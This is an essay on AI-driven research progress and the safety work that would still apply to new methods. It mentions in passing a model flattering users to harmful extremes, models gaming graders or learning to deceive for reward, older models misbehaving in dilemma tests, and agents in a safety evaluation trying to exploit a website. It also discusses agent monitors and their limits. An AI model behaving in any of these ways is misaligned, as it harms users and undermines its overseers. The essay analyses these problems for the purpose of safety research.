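The best evidence that AI can find new methods comes from algorithms. One example is matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation. The usual procedure for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. A larger table can be cut into four blocks, each block into four more, and so on. The saving repeats at every level, so Strassen's method takes about n^2.81 multiplications. Tables with 1,024 rows can be cut this way ten times, which reduces the count from 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) to 7¹⁰ (about 282 million).

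By 2024, mathematicians had shown that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most about 2.371, and many expected this bound to reach 2 eventually. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes two results from OpenAI's models that together put the exponent at exactly 2.25. On 2 October, OpenAI published a proof that 2.25 is achievable. Several mathematicians soon proved it again in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm. On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in the proof language Lean.

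So current methods can produce an algorithm that experts had failed to find in half a century. But Maier points out that the discovery will not make neural networks cheaper to run, because the exponent describes how the work grows for enormous matrices and ignores practical overheads. A more modest result had more practical effect. In 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, in which language models repeatedly propose and revise programs, had found a better way to divide up matrix multiplications on Google's chips, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

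*OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's November proof needed an intermediate result about how hard it is to check that every item in a list is different. That result settled another question from the 1970s, but nobody at OpenAI noticed. Two outside mathematicians spotted the connection after publication. An AI system could likewise come up with an important idea about learning without anyone recognising it, at least for a while.

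Recognising a good learning method is harder than checking a proof. A computer can check a proof line by line, and AlphaEvolve can time a program, but nobody can prove that a new kind of network will become generally intelligent. Researchers have to build it, train it and see what it can do, which takes computing power and a reliable test.

### Reed's argument that practice is the bottleneck

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated researchers will lack trustworthy tests. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but he denies that this would quickly produce a system better than people at everything. His argument has five steps.

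1. Skill at most tasks comes only from practising them.
2. For most tasks, AI companies do not have the data that such practice requires.
3. Learning more from each example would not help, because for most tasks the relevant data does not exist at all.
4. Simulations would not help either. An automated researcher cannot tell whether a model has improved at a task that neither of them understands, and some facts, such as what customers will want, do not exist until people act.
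5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

Reed considers programming the exception because the code on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. He compares training on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

Goodhart's law could mislead an automated laboratory. Suppose a model scores 60 on a management test and would score 50 for its performance in a real manager's job. One proposed change teaches it phrases that graders like, which raises its test score to 80 and its real performance to 51. Another teaches it to find out what staff are worried about, which raises its test score to 70 and its real performance to 60. A laboratory that judges changes only by test scores will keep the wrong one, and the faster it works, the more wrong changes it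 will keep. Reed gives a real example from programming. He says that the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used test.

The first step is too strong as stated, because some abilities do carry over. Fable 5.2 succeeded with robots it had not explicitly trained to control, and practice at mathematics improved results in science and coding. But transfer has been strongest between similar tasks, and Reed is right that companies still build many training exercises one at a time. He cites Mechanize, a firm that sells these exercises, where each engineer spends about a week on one that corrects a single failure.

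The third step has a bigger gap. Reed is correct that no model, however efficient, can learn from data that does not exist. But a new employee also starts with no data about the particular job and collects it in the first few weeks. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person could do the same, so the missing data would delay it by weeks rather than decades. Building such a machine would require a better learning method, which the automated researchers would be looking for.

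Reed anticipates this reply. He doubts that researchers working only in a data centre could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on, and notes that evolution had such a set. But evolution is a poor example for his case. It shaped human learning on problems such as finding food and living in small groups, and people now use the result to learn calculus and fly aeroplanes. A learning method can evidently work far beyond the problems it was selected on. Researchers could also test a method on a varied set of languages, games and software that are new to it, and these don't have to be real commercial problems. It is uncertain how far success on such tests would carry over to managing a company, and Reed may be right on that narrower point.

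Reed's fourth step is most persuasive where success depends on other people's choices. No simulation can reliably predict which restaurant a town will like, because the townspeople don't know yet. Proving a theorem or designing a learning algorithm does not depend on such choices. AI research is also one of the few jobs that AI companies can practise in-house with real feedback. Reed largely concedes this when he exempts coding and notes that Anthropic is its own customer for it. His argument therefore does not rule out the indirect route. It mainly implies that a newly discovered method will need time in the real world before it is good at everything.

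Recent measurements fit that prediction fairly well. METR found the doubling in scores on well-defined tasks, and Lorica cautions that it may not apply to messier work. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a trial of six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its index of general capability. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Both findings can be true if AI research speeds up while models still need practice at other kinds of work before they improve at them.

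### Safety work on methods that people already know

If people or AI may develop a new method, it is reasonable to ask whether safety research on current models is worth doing. Much of this research concerns alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Doubts about AI safety research as a whole are old, and Kruel used them in 2012 to argue against donating to it.

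In *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016), the safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for studying how to align AI built with known methods. He thought people might build AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. A large neural network might reproduce the quick judgements that people make without deliberating. Developers could add memory and other simple components, then train the whole system with some form of reinforcement learning. Nobody knew how to align such a system, and Christiano saw no reason to expect that building it would reveal how. Because researchers might already know what AGI would look like, he concluded that they could not use uncertainty about its form as a reason to put off the problem.

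Christiano did not need to show that known methods would be enough, only that the chance was too large to ignore. His argument has aged well so far, because the reasoning models of 2026 are large networks with reinforcement learning, much as he described. Its weight today depends on two quantities. Let p be the probability that AGI comes from known methods, and t the share of current safety work that would still apply if it does not. The fraction of the work that one should expect to be useful is

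p + (1 − p) × t

If p is 0.3 and t is 0.2, both invented figures, the result is 0.44. Someone who takes the spear comparison seriously might put p at 0.05. The result would then depend almost entirely on t, and would be 0.05 if nothing carried over and 0.53 if half did.

Byrnes, who expects AGI to learn mainly from rewards rather than by imitating text, thinks it would need largely different safety work. The reasoning is that a language model first learns how people write, including how they explain their decisions and what they disapprove of, and alignment training can build on this. A system that learned from rewards alone would lack that starting point and might discover that deceiving people earns more reward than helping them.

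Some of today's safety work may carry over to new methods while other parts may not. Sutton's proposed agent, which would never stop learning, is a useful test case.

| Safety work | What it relies on | Use on Sutton's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping a model's character with written examples | Pretraining on human text | Little |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | Reasoning in words | Little |
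| Tracing the features inside a network | A network with parts that people can interpret | Some, with new tools |
| Testing a model before release | A model that stays the same afterwards | Limited, because the agent would change |
| Monitoring and blocking actions | Actions that pass through computers people control | Most |

Of today's safety methods, monitoring depends least on how a system learned. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor picks out about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and staff read roughly the 50 most serious. The same arrangement could be used to monitor an agent of almost any design, but it might not contain one much more capable than the monitors.

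Alignment training is more fragile, even among current models. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic experimented on older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved in a test made of fictional dilemmas. Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on their ethical dilemmas worked better and reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is a different task from acting well. Training on documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

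The experiment suggests that reasons carry over better than examples of correct behaviour, but it would be risky to assume that this will reliably hold. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If training often fails to carry over between situations within the same model, we shouldn't count on it carrying over to a system that learns differently. For this kind of work, t is probably low.

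The indirect route could leave safety researchers less time. People who develop a new method by hand may spend years on small versions of it, which safety researchers can study. Automated researchers might get from the idea to a powerful system much faster. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a future in which AI improves itself, limited only by computing power, and is least certain about whether alignment can be solved there. Rare faults in one generation could multiply in later ones while people understood the systems less and less. Monitoring and rules about who may run large experiments would then matter more, since neither requires a theory of the new method.

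### Yudkowsky's argument that no alarm will sound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the charity behind the 2011 fundraising appeal, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there will be no clear sign that AGI is close, or at least none that people agree on. Many people would prefer to wait for such a sign before spending heavily on safety.

Yudkowsky expected people to respond to progress in AI as students had responded to smoke in a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. The students were filling in forms when smoke was let into the room. Of those who were alone, 75 per cent reported it. Groups of three reported it only 38 per cent of the time, and a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10 per cent of the time. People look to each other to decide whether something is an emergency, and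 each sees the others staying calm. A fire alarm solves this by letting everybody know that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Experts may not see a breakthrough coming either. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction in uranium at about 10 per cent, and in December 1942 he ran the first one. Yudkowsky argues that a technology can feel decades away to the people working on it until they know how to build it, which may be very late in its development.

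The events of 2026 are a fair test of his argument because Anthropic's safety policy had already defined a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic meets it when its models are improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's investigation and concluded that Anthropic already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

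Even with a numerical threshold, then, informed people disagree about whether it has been passed, partly because the public cannot see the main evidence. Experts were also surprised. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Still, the threshold gave people something definite to dispute, which the students lacked. If Reed's argument is right, it offers some further reassurance, because outsiders can watch a system that has to practise in the wider economy.

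Yudkowsky's argument shows that the lack of an agreed warning is poor evidence that AGI is far away, because the warning would probably be missing whether AGI was near or far. It does not show that AGI is near.

### Harm from systems that are not general

Some safety work is worthwhile whatever anyone believes about AGI. *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that an expert who wanted to make a biological weapon would need help only with biology. Large cyberattacks likewise require skill in one field. The article also mentions GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that flattered its users to an extreme degree and may have contributed to several suicides. It accepts that the risk of losing control of AI altogether does depend on general intelligence.

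Uneven ability makes such harms more likely to come first. A model can be far above human level at finding weaknesses in software long before it can manage an office. Epoch AI published a report on three incidents in October in which AI agents taking part in another organisation's safety evaluation had tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch AI's website. Four days after publishing the report, Epoch AI announced that no model had met its standard for employees.
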